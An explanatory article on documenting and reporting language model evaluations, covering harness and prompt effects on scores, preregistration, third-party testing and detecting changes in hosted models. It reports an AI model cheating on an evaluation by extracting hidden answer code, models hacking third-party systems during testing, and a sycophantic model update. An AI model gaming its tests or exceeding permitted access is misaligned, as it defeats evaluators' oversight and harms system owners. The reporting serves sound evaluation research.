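# Transparency standards for language model evaluation pipelines

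## What an evaluation pipeline is and what documenting it involves

Developers of large language models publish test scores with nearly every release, usually as a percentage of questions answered correctly or tasks completed. An evaluation pipeline is the whole series of steps behind such a score, from choosing the test items to publishing and interpreting the result. Most pipelines start from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a scoring method. Evaluators then decide how to word the prompts, which version of the model to test and through which service, how much reasoning the model may do before it answers, what software runs the test, and what counts as a right answer. Changing these choices can change a model's score by more than the difference between two rival models' scores.

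Documenting the pipeline means recording the choices in enough detail that someone outside the team can tell how the team got the number. Transparency standards specify which choices a developer should disclose, in what form and to whom. Some are templates that people fill in, and others are shared data formats that software can read.

### One question's route to a percentage

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. One item, in US foreign policy, asks how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation. The correct answer, option A, is that it damaged support for the US model of political economy and capitalism.

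That question represents a much larger set that the benchmark's makers could have asked. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 12.3% took their items solely from datasets that were easy to get, while another 27.0% did so in part. Their example of the risk is AIME, a mathematics exam whose problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy because calculators are not allowed. A good score on it would not predict performance on problems with larger numbers. Readers who do not know how the makers chose the items cannot know how far the score generalises to other questions. The developer may also not have run every item. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks itself, OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software,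 because of infrastructure trouble. Some items may also have leaked into the model's training data. As Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) point out in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, this inflates scores and is hard to establish when the developer keeps the training data secret.

A prompt template then adds an instruction, labels for the options, and often a few solved examples to the question (a test with five examples is called "five-shot"). Epoch AI found that four public code libraries each use a different prompt to run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. When it tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. With 198 questions and a score near 77%, one standard error is about three points. Wording therefore probably matters less for current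 reasoning models on simple tests than it once did, but readers still need the prompt to begin separating the effect of wording from noise in a six-point gap.

The prompt then goes to a model, whose name alone does not identify exactly what was tested. Companies update models, and the same open model can give different results depending on which company serves it. Epoch AI found that some services cut answers short and others returned errors, which it counted as failures in that experiment. In one case the reasoning-effort setting for gpt-oss never reached the service, so all three effort levels performed the same. If the developer does not record the model's version and how it was accessed, readers may mistake a fault in the service for a lack of ability in the model.

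Generation settings control how the model answers. They include temperature (how random the output is), maximum output length and reasoning effort. The largest gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens (word fragments) to run GPQA-Diamond properly, but some services set a lower limit. Readers who do not know the limit cannot tell whether the model answered incorrectly or was cut off before it finished.

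The harness is the software that sends the items to the model, collects the answers and scores them. In tests where the model works as an agent over many steps, the harness includes a scaffold, which supplies tools and manages the steps. Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold alone changes scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The scaffold is part of elicitation, the evaluators' term for the prompting, tools and other effort used to bring out a model's best performance on a test. If the elicitation is undocumented, a low score may reflect either a weak model or too little effort on elicitation.

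Suppose the model replies to the foreign policy question with a paragraph ending "so I would go with A". The harness has to extract the "A", usually with a text pattern, which can miss an answer that a human would recognise. In 21.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, the model must use a specific output format, which can be difficult in itself. Unless the developer documents the extraction rule, readers can't tell whether an answer was marked wrong because the model didn't know it or because the model didn't format it as required.

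Grading is simple here because it only requires checking whether the letter matches. Of the reviewed benchmarks, 81.3% rely at least in part on this kind of exact matching. Open-ended answers need another method, and 17.1% of the benchmarks use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. Dhar and colleagues list biases in such judges towards answers in a certain position and towards longer answers. If the judge is undisclosed, readers therefore can't tell how much of a score reflects the tested model's quality and how much reflects the judge's biases.

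Our question has by now been graded one or zero, and its score is averaged with thousands of others. Averaging the 57 subject scores gives small subjects the same weight as large ones, whereas averaging over all questions gives large subjects more weight. In the forum thread *MMLU reproducibility issue* (2023), a user averaged the subject scores and could not reproduce the number on a public leaderboard, whose operators had their own post-processing code. An average also hides the spread. Meta's model LLaMA 65B averaged 63.4 on MMLU, but scored 72.9 on the social science part and 51.7 on the science and mathematics part. Disaggregated results (separate scores for each subject, group, language or risk) show such differences. Instance-level data include each item, the model's answer and its grade, so that an outsider can redo the extraction, the grading and the averaging. Uncertainty is often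 missing too, as only 16.0% of the reviewed benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The last stage is interpretation. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities, so a model that does well on mathematics problems is said to "have" mathematical reasoning. If the publisher of a score doesn't define what the test is meant to measure, readers will infer a definition from the benchmark's name.

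### LLaMA 65B at 63.7 and 48.8

The best-known case of one benchmark name covering different pipelines dates from 2023. The models and code have since changed, but it remains the most clearly explained discrepancy of this kind. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Meta's LLaMA models, reported a five-shot MMLU score of 63.4 for LLaMA 65B. The Open LLM Leaderboard, run by the model-sharing company Hugging Face, showed a far lower score for the same model, and users wanted to know why.

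Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three versions of the MMLU test run on the same models: the code from the benchmark's creators at Berkeley, Stanford's HELM harness, and the harness from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, which the leaderboard used. All three used the same questions and five solved examples. The prompts differed slightly. For instance, EleutherAI's left out the line naming the subject and put "Choices:" before the options. The versions differed more in what they counted as the model's answer.

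A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The Berkeley code looked only at the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest. A model that would really have continued with some irrelevant word (Hugging Face's example is "Zygote") could still earn the point, provided the right letter beat the other three. HELM let the model produce its most probable token from the whole vocabulary, so "Zygote" was simply wrong. EleutherAI's harness, as it stood in January 2023, compared the probabilities of whole answers, letter and text together. For option $i$, made up of tokens $w_{i,1}, \dots, w_{i,n_i}$, it computed

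$$s_i = \sum_{t=1}^{n_i} \log P(w_{i,t} \mid \text{prompt}, w_{i,1}, \dots, w_{i,t-1})$$

and took the option with the highest total. Each further token can only lower the sum, which is why such code may also divide it by $n_i$. In our example, the model no longer had to find "A" the likeliest letter. It had to find a long sentence about political economy likelier, word by word, than three other sentences.

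| Model | Berkeley code | HELM | EleutherAI harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

LLaMA 65B beats Falcon 40B under two of the methods and loses to it under the third. Readers also cannot apply a fixed correction, because EleutherAI's method lowered LLaMA 65B's score by about 15 points, barely changed LLaMA 7B's, and raised GPT-NeoX 20B's from roughly chance to a third of the questions correct. Hugging Face varied the prompt and the scoring together, so its results do not separate their effects.

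Later accounts, including *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), quote the pair as 63.7 and 48.8. The 63.7 is the HELM figure from Hugging Face's rerun. Hugging Face's own text gives it as the published score, but the figure in the LLaMA paper is 63.4. This is a small error of the kind that happens when people quote a score without its evaluation settings.

Contributors to EleutherAI's harness then rewrote its MMLU test to match the Berkeley code, and Hugging Face began rerunning the leaderboard. But more than two dozen harnesses now exist, and scores from nominally identical evaluations can still differ by as much as 20 points, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*.

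### A 2026 score with its reasoning effort attached

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which lists a reasoning-effort level, a harness and a cost with every score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at "max" effort with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% at "high" effort with a harness named Provider Adapter.

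The harnesses differ in what the model can carry over from one move to the next. Under Standard, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. Provider Adapter preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays usable. Under Standard, the score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 54.8% at high, 59.3% at "xhigh" and 62.7% at max. Under Provider Adapter, the same four levels scored between 98.4% and 99.9%. A report therefore needs to state the harness as well as the effort setting, because "GPT-6 Astra, high effort" could mean 54.8% or 99.9%. Under Standard, max effort cost less than medium, about $26,000 compared with about $48,000, because the model finished the games in fewer actions when it reasoned more.

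The summary of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" in a sentence that names neither the harness nor the effort level. The omission is a little surprising because, in late July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had blamed the low score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a harness that discarded its reasoning. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, told The Decoder that providers might use different general-purpose settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

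The testing firm Artificial Analysis includes the effort level in the model's name. Its *GPT-6 Astra (max)* gives the model 61 points on an index that combines nine evaluations. But in November its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6 Astra on a par with a model that scored 57. The later article refers to newer versions of several tests, so the index had probably changed in between. Anyone comparing the two scores would need to know the index version as well as the effort level.

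### Who runs the test

First-party evaluation is testing by the model's developer, and third-party evaluation is testing by an outside body. Developers publish most of their own results in a model report, a document about the model and its tests that they usually call a model card or system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has a change log and chapters on training data, internal deployment, safeguards, and biological, chemical and cybersecurity capabilities.

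Developers have an interest in high scores, but a gap between first-party and third-party scores does not prove that the developer inflated its result. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) noted that Google's paper on its Gemini model gave a five-shot MMLU score of 71.8%, while outside researchers got 65.22%. It also noted that many developers disclosed too little about their prompts for others to recreate them, so a gap like this could come from inflation or from a difference in setup. Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA scores with its own runs for models from 2023 to 2025 and found that most agreed closely. That is reassuring, but GPQA is a fairly simple benchmark. Agentic tests involve scaffolds and tools, which leave much more room for scores to differ without inflation.

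### What a good record leaves open

A well-documented evaluation can still produce an unreliable result. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures how long a software task AI agents can complete, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same kind of harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR described this openly and warned that its measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated the cheating. A careful benchmark can also be poorly reported, as when a press release gives only a percentage.

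Reproducibility, comparability and construct validity are also easy to confuse, and the LLaMA 65B scores illustrate the differences. Reproducibility is whether others can run the same evaluation and obtain a compatible result. Hugging Face published the exact code versions it had used, so others can rerun the old EleutherAI test and should get a score very close to 48.8. A reproducible result can still be incorrect, and Dhar and colleagues mention software bugs that persist even when results reproduce. Comparability is whether two scores arose under conditions similar enough to compare them, and 48.8 and 63.4 did not, even if each is perfectly reproducible. Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Neither score shows whether picking one of four options amounts to "language understanding", and more detail about the harness would not show it either.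 Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered some evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark.

A developer can disclose different amounts to different audiences. The GPT-6.2 System Card is public, so anyone can criticise it, but anyone can also learn from it how to misuse a model or train for a test. A developer might give a regulator more, such as the full questions and answers of a biological weapons test, and publish only the score. An evaluator working under contract may also get access to the model itself. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw reasoning. When such an evaluator states publicly that it has seen details missing from the public report, its statement is an attestation, and readers have to take it partly on trust. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's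 communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication.

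## Whether documented evaluations deserve more trust

Anyone who relies on METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore trusting both METR and OpenAI to some degree. Supporters of transparency standards think fuller documentation would give readers better grounds for that trust. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They expect it to increase public trust in developers' safety claims, among other benefits, though a developer can gain trust without having earned it.

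The philosopher Onora O'Neill addressed this problem in *A Question of Trust*, the BBC's Reith Lectures of 2002, and in later work. Trust is an audience's attitude towards a person or institution, and trustworthiness is a quality of the person or institution being judged. O'Neill argues that more trust is a poor goal, because trusting someone untrustworthy is a mistake. In her view, people should aim to trust the trustworthy and distrust the rest, which means judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. She also doubts that transparency is a remedy. Publishing more ends secrecy, but it need not end deception, and a large amount of unsorted material can confuse an audience that cannot assess it.

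A lab with careful evaluators and a two-paragraph report may be trustworthy, but outsiders have little to go on. Another lab may win trust with 200 pages that nobody has checked. On O'Neill's view, documentation is worth having if it brings trust closer to trustworthiness, and sometimes that means lowering trust. The case that it does so rests on four premises:

1. Disclosure lets competent outsiders find errors in an evaluation.
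2. Some outsiders do check.
3. What they find reaches the developer and the people who rely on the score.
4. Those people then adjust their trust to the quality of the evidence.

McCaslin and colleagues make most of this argument when they attribute the credibility of science to transparency, which lets others scrutinise, replicate and build on a finding. Documentation might also help more directly, because a developer who expects someone to check may take more care from the start, even if nobody reads the report. That effect still requires a realistic chance that someone would catch an error, so it also depends on the first two premises.

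### Finding errors from a document

The dispute over LLaMA 65B's MMLU score supports the view that disclosure exposes errors. Hugging Face could trace the gap in scores to differences between versions of the test because the code for all of them was public. McCaslin and colleagues give a smaller example from OpenAI's report on its o3 model, which included ProtocolQA, a published benchmark about laboratory protocols. OpenAI had changed the questions from multiple choice to open-ended to make the test harder and more realistic. Because OpenAI disclosed the change, readers know not to compare the score with earlier ones. Without that disclosure, they might have attributed a lower score to a weaker model.

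In both examples, the people who wrote the code or the report were being open, but a dishonest developer can leave out or falsify the part that matters. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests on its diesel cars as a reason for strong transparency norms. The case is arguably a better argument for independent testing than for documentation. Volkswagen's software detected official tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road, and a fuller description of the laboratory procedure would not have helped them much.

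Outsiders can often find honest mistakes from the document alone, such as an averaging error or a token limit that cut answers short. To find concealment, they usually need the model itself, or at least instance-level data. A reporting standard still makes deception riskier. If a form includes a question about omitted benchmarks, a developer who wants to hide some has to lie or leave the answer visibly blank.

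### Who does the checking

Some outsiders do check evaluations on a large scale. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, measured, among other things, how often papers underreport the configuration of the models they tested. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks. Such audits also find obstacles to further checking. In a 2024 assessment of benchmark quality, Reuel and colleagues found that 17 of 24 benchmarks lacked easy-to-run scripts for replicating their published results.

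A more worrying objection is that checking may not keep up. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues that AI capabilities are growing rapidly while the capacity to check them is not, and calls the widening gap "verification asymmetry". Taylor, who established the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, mentions that in the summer of 2026 an OpenAI system produced new mathematics along with proofs that others could check, and several developers disclosed that their models had hacked third-party systems during testing. A mathematician can check a proof using only the proof itself, but someone checking a benchmark score also needs the model, the test items, the same settings and enough money, which for some of ARC Prize's runs meant tens of thousands of dollars.

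Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-FACETS* that existing evaluation tools require programming skill and a working software environment. This shuts out many of the people whose job is oversight, including compliance officers and specialists in fields such as medicine, who may be legally responsible for overseeing a system. Lucas and colleagues built a browser-based tool to lower this barrier, but such a tool is more useful for testing a model's outputs than for auditing a developer's published score.

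The people who can check an evaluation may depend on the companies they are checking. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with third-party evaluators amid questions about the state of the science and the field's independence. METR's non-disclosure agreement is one reason for such questions.

The premise requires only that some outsiders check, and a handful of funded groups is probably enough for a famous benchmark. The premise looks weakest for obscure in-house tests in long model reports, which few people have a reason to rerun and which the developer may not have released.

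### Whether findings arrive, and what readers do with them

Developers sometimes respond to findings quickly. Contributors to EleutherAI's harness, for example, rewrote its MMLU test soon after the LLaMA dispute. It is harder to establish how often AI companies respond to outside evaluations of their own models. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* analyses publicly available evidence on this, but that evidence is incomplete because a company can fix a flaw or shelve a report without announcing it.

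Reaching users is harder because they want different things. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, write that benchmark performance may be useful to AI researchers or customers but is unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes its own disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope consults for it.) Lucas and colleagues argue more generally that transparency is a relation between information and an audience, so the same output can be transparent to an engineer and opaque to a compliance officer. Most people will therefore hear about an evaluation from an intermediary, who may leave out the conditions.

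For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues interviewed 30 people as they worked with standard or interactive model cards and thought aloud. Some were experts in machine learning or AI ethics, and others were analysts without that expertise. Interviews like these can show where readers get stuck and what makes them sceptical, but measuring how much a card improves understanding would require a comparison with readers who had no card.

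Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, came closer to an experiment. They wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and found a moderate association with higher weekly downloads. If the cards caused the increase, they made people more willing to use models that hadn't changed. Users may have been reasonably wary of undocumented models and now had the information they needed, or they may have taken a detailed card as a sign of quality, but download counts can't show which.

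The best-controlled evidence is less direct, because it concerns a formula for apartment prices rather than a model report. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) describes preregistered experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a simple statistical model. Some could see the model's inner workings and others could not. Participants who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who saw a clear model were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This result fits O'Neill's worry about unsorted information and counts against assuming that people who see more will judge better. A more direct test would show readers the same score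 with and without its documentation and ask them what conclusions the score supports.

### What the Zero Energy disclosures change

A government report from December 2026 offers a way to examine what individual disclosures do. The UK's AI Security Institute tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a "cyber range", or simulated computer network that a model tries to compromise without human help. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this was its hardest range to date and, unlike an earlier one, had no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the network and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

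| Model | Runs solved | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve runs is a small sample. If the runs were independent and the true success rate were $p$, the chance of twelve successes in a row would be $p^{12}$, which falls below 5% once $p$ is under about 0.78. So a success rate much below 78% on this network is unlikely. All the runs took place on the same network, so they can't show how success would vary between networks. The table also counts only completed runs, which matters a little because an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. The institute disclosed this, so a reader who prefers to count that run as a failure can use 11 of 12 instead.

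*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026) states in its abstract that the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which normally make a model refuse or limit help with hacking, and that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. This is a sensible choice for a capability test. The results support a claim about what the models are capable of, but not about what a member of the public could get the released version to do, which also depends on how well the safeguards hold. McCaslin and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which developers report only results with safeguards on, so a model looks less dangerous than it would be if someone found a way round them. A reader who doesn't know which setup the evaluator used could overestimate what the public can do with the released model or underestimate the danger if its safeguards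 are bypassed.

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a press account of the test's limits, explains that because of this, the result leaves open whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network. Without the disclosure, "compromised a hardened company network in every run" would sound like a prediction about real companies, many of which have security teams.

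The setup error also narrows the claim, because it gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They still had no login credentials, but they effectively began as an attacker who already has a foothold. The test therefore supports the claim that the models can get from a foothold to full compromise, but gives much weaker support to the claim that they can break in from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. If all three models had the extra access, the comparison between them still holds, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed with the same access. However, the institute notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

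Other disclosed conditions made the test harder in some ways and easier in others. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to navigate. The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks the models can probably do more. It also concludes that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of the company's risk framework. One criterion for that tier is being able to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from only a high-level goal. The conditions above only slightly weaken the institute's conclusion, because the criterion is about capability.

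Constantin's headline gives the time as five hours, but that was the fastest run (5 hours 18 minutes, at an estimated $50), and the median was about three times as long. The article itself reports the median, the disabled safeguards and the misconfiguration. Some coverage said the model did in five hours what took humans five months. Thesis9 pointed out that this compares the time taken to pass the test with the time taken to build it. An outsider could make that correction because the institute had explained what the five months were for.

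Almost nobody can repeat the test, since the public has no access to a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, so readers have to rely on the institute. In O'Neill's terms, the admission of the setup error counts in favour of the institute's honesty and slightly against its competence. The error weakened the institute's own headline result, so admitting it is better evidence of honesty than admitting a harmless one would be. It still isn't proof, because an organisation could admit a small fault and hide a large one.

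### Access and validity

The institute could run this test because it had a pre-release version of the model. Key AI companies have also committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, but *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) asks how to ensure that the results are useful. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) similarly asks whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight.

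In practice, it is easy to confuse access with evidence. Access gives an evaluator only the opportunity to collect evidence. An evaluator with a login and a helpful contact at the company may still learn nothing relevant to the safety claim, because it had only three days or because the company chose the tests. Even excellent access may not settle a question, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. When a model report states that an outside body tested the model before release, readers learn that the evaluator had some access. They also need to know what it tested, under which conditions, and what result would have changed its conclusion.

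Still, without access the institute could not have measured what the Astra models do when safeguards are off, and a better-designed arrangement can produce more evidence from that access. Google DeepMind has piloted one such design. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes using cryptographically secure environments to build trust in proprietary benchmarks. In principle, blinding both sides means that the developer doesn't see the test items and the evaluator doesn't see the model's internals. That would ease the worry that a developer had trained on the questions, though it would not improve the questions themselves.

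A fully documented test may still contain bad questions. McCaslin and colleagues say explicitly that their standard covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the underlying evaluation. Carro, Burnell and colleagues go further in *PREP-Eval*, warning that factsheets filled in after an evaluation can "wash questionable practices a posteriori, giving a false sense of quality". They cite work by Ivanova on two well-known kinds of test, one of commonsense reasoning about pronouns and one of theory of mind (understanding what others believe). Models did impressively on both at first, but substantially worse once researchers added proper controls. Documenting the original tests more fully would not have changed the scores or supplied the missing controls.

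Defenders of documentation can answer that someone has to notice the missing controls, and would look for them in the description of the test. ISED, Canada's innovation department, takes this position in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which calls on evaluators to state what they are measuring, how they measured it and why those choices suit the purpose, so that the audience can assess construct validity before trusting the results. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) borrows two questions from the journal clubs where young scientists learn to criticise papers: what did the researchers actually measure, and what claims does that support? Readers cannot answer either question if the report leaves out the method.

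A full report makes an evaluation easier to assess, but someone competent still has to assess it. Until then, a complete record of an invalid test looks much like a complete record of a valid one, and readers have little reason to raise their confidence in the result.

### Fixing the plan before the results

Documentation written after the fact has another weakness, which is that the writer already knows which results look good. Suppose a developer tries a model under 11 configurations that are in truth equally good, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The expected value of the best score is then about

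$$\mu + 1.59\,\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the model's true average. If $\sigma$ is two points, the developer gains about three points by reporting only the best configuration. It can describe that configuration in perfect detail, and anyone who reruns it will probably get a lower score without knowing why. Dropping unflattering benchmarks or switching metrics can have the same effect.

Preregistration limits this freedom. Before collecting data, researchers put their plan in a time-stamped repository so that readers can later compare it with the report. Carro and colleagues' preregistration protocol for AI evaluations has six phases: setting goals, designing the evaluation, planning the project, collecting data, analysing it and drawing conclusions. Evaluators register at the end of the third phase. By then they should have written down the evaluation's purpose, the criteria for success, their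 methods and reasons for choosing them, and how they will analyse the data. When they finish, they add the final report to the registration and explain every departure from the plan.

If the developer with 11 configurations registered one of them as the main test, it can still run the other ten, but it has to present them as later additions. If it registered all 11 but reports only one, readers will notice that ten are missing. Carro and colleagues stress that evaluators may deviate and explore as much as they like, provided they say so. *Frontier Lag*, for example, registered its protocol on the Open Science Framework, a public repository, and lists its deviations in a separate section.

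An evaluator can cheat by running the evaluation first and registering it afterwards. Carro and colleagues suggest that feedback on the plan discourages this, because even a small change requested by a reviewer would spoil the secretly collected results. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) has a neater solution, which is to register the evaluation before the model exists, so that nobody can secretly test it first. (P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result.) The researchers first ran 11 configurations on two tasks with 14 existing models from four companies. On March 25, 2026, they registered the datasets, configurations, rules for reading and excluding answers, and thresholds, together with rules for which future models would qualify. They then ran the registered protocol on the six eligible models that came out later.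 The method suits outside researchers better than developers, who have their own models long before release.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), which describes a reporting system from the EvalEval Coalition, includes a criterion for whether the makers of an evaluation publicly registered its design before building it. This is stricter than registration before data collection, because someone who has already seen how a model behaves can choose test items that make it look good.

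Preregistration leaves some gaps. It does not ensure that a test is valid. Carro and colleagues also allow evaluators to register privately, perhaps sharing the plan with a review board. This is understandable for sensitive tests, but it prevents the public from comparing the plan with the report. A developer could also register several evaluations privately and reveal only the one that went well, unless someone keeps a complete list. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol will need a repository but do not specify who should run it.

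The common complaint about preregistration is that it takes too much work at the start. Carro and colleagues reply that planning early avoids wasteful surprises, such as discovering after data collection that there are too few data points for the intended analysis. They concede that their protocol is a poor fit for evaluations on very short timelines, purely exploratory work and routine tests with settled methods. The concession about timelines is a problem because outsiders would most like to see a plan for tests of dangerous capabilities, which McCaslin and colleagues describe developers running on aggressive commercial schedules. But the conflict may be smaller than it looks. According to Carro and colleagues, the AI Security Institute said in 2024 that it uses preregistration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining their quality.

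## How records help monitor and update models and tests

Evaluation records are also useful long after publication, because both models and tests change. The person who most needs an old record may be a member of the team that wrote it, trying to work out a few months later why a score has changed. The team may also need the record to notice that a deployed model has changed, decide whether an update is an improvement, or replace a stale test. A test goes stale when most models score near the top (saturation) or when its items leak into training data.

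| Task | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Noticing a change in a deployed model | Model snapshot, service and date; prompts, system prompt and generation settings; judge version; earlier answers from repeated runs |
| Judging an update | Each item's answers and grades for both versions; benchmark, harness and judge versions; number of runs; which items are related |
| Replacing a stale test | Benchmark version and list of corrections; item results for many models; dates when items became public; stored answers that someone can regrade |

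### Noticing that a hosted model has changed

Most people use language models through a company's servers, so the company can change a model without telling them. In April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became unusually agreeable after a training update, which OpenAI rolled back within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that the model kept its name throughout, so researchers who had tested it days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

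*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found a more dramatic change when it compared October tests of ChatGPT-5 with the benchmark's original August results, both obtained through the same API (the interface that lets software query a model). In August the model showed roughly ten times as many negative behaviours as positive ones, and by October that ratio had roughly reversed. A difference in setup could explain some of this, but GPT-4o scored about the same both times, so a change in ChatGPT-5 itself is more likely.

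A product can get worse while the underlying model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints in spring 2026 to three changes in its coding product. Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and added an instruction to keep text short. A record of only the model's name would not have shown any of these changes. Users can keep records too. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) mentions an outside user's audit of 6,852 session files.

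A dated model name is more precise than a general one, but it does not fully identify what produced an answer. Ristea and Mavroudis repeatedly sent the same prompt, with fixed settings, to six OpenAI model names over two months. Four of the names were dated snapshots. They collected 69,600 "system fingerprints", codes that OpenAI describes as identifying the configuration behind an answer. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and no single code came with more than 18.8% of the answers for any name.

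A new code may only mean different hardware or serving software, though, and the answers may be much the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored the models' output instead. They queried 189 endpoints (a particular model at a particular provider) every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Because they used a high threshold and a different period, the two studies do not strictly conflict, but together they suggest that OpenAI's fingerprints change much more often than its models' behaviour. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might have expected more stability because the weights are public.

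Chauvin and colleagues' method is very cheap. It sends the letter "x", asks for a single token, and records the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. For each token $i$, it averages these over a batch of requests from before and a batch from after the possible change, giving $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$. The test statistic is the average gap across $k$ tokens:

$$S=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

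Shuffling the requests between the two batches many times and recomputing $S$ each time shows whether $S$ is larger than chance would produce. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions from MMLU. The main limitation is that only 23% of the endpoints Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *API-TAIL* (2026) uses only the returned text to detect providers that secretly answer some requests with a different model. In 13 of 16 settings, its method had at least a 69% chance of detecting a substitute that answered 10% of requests.

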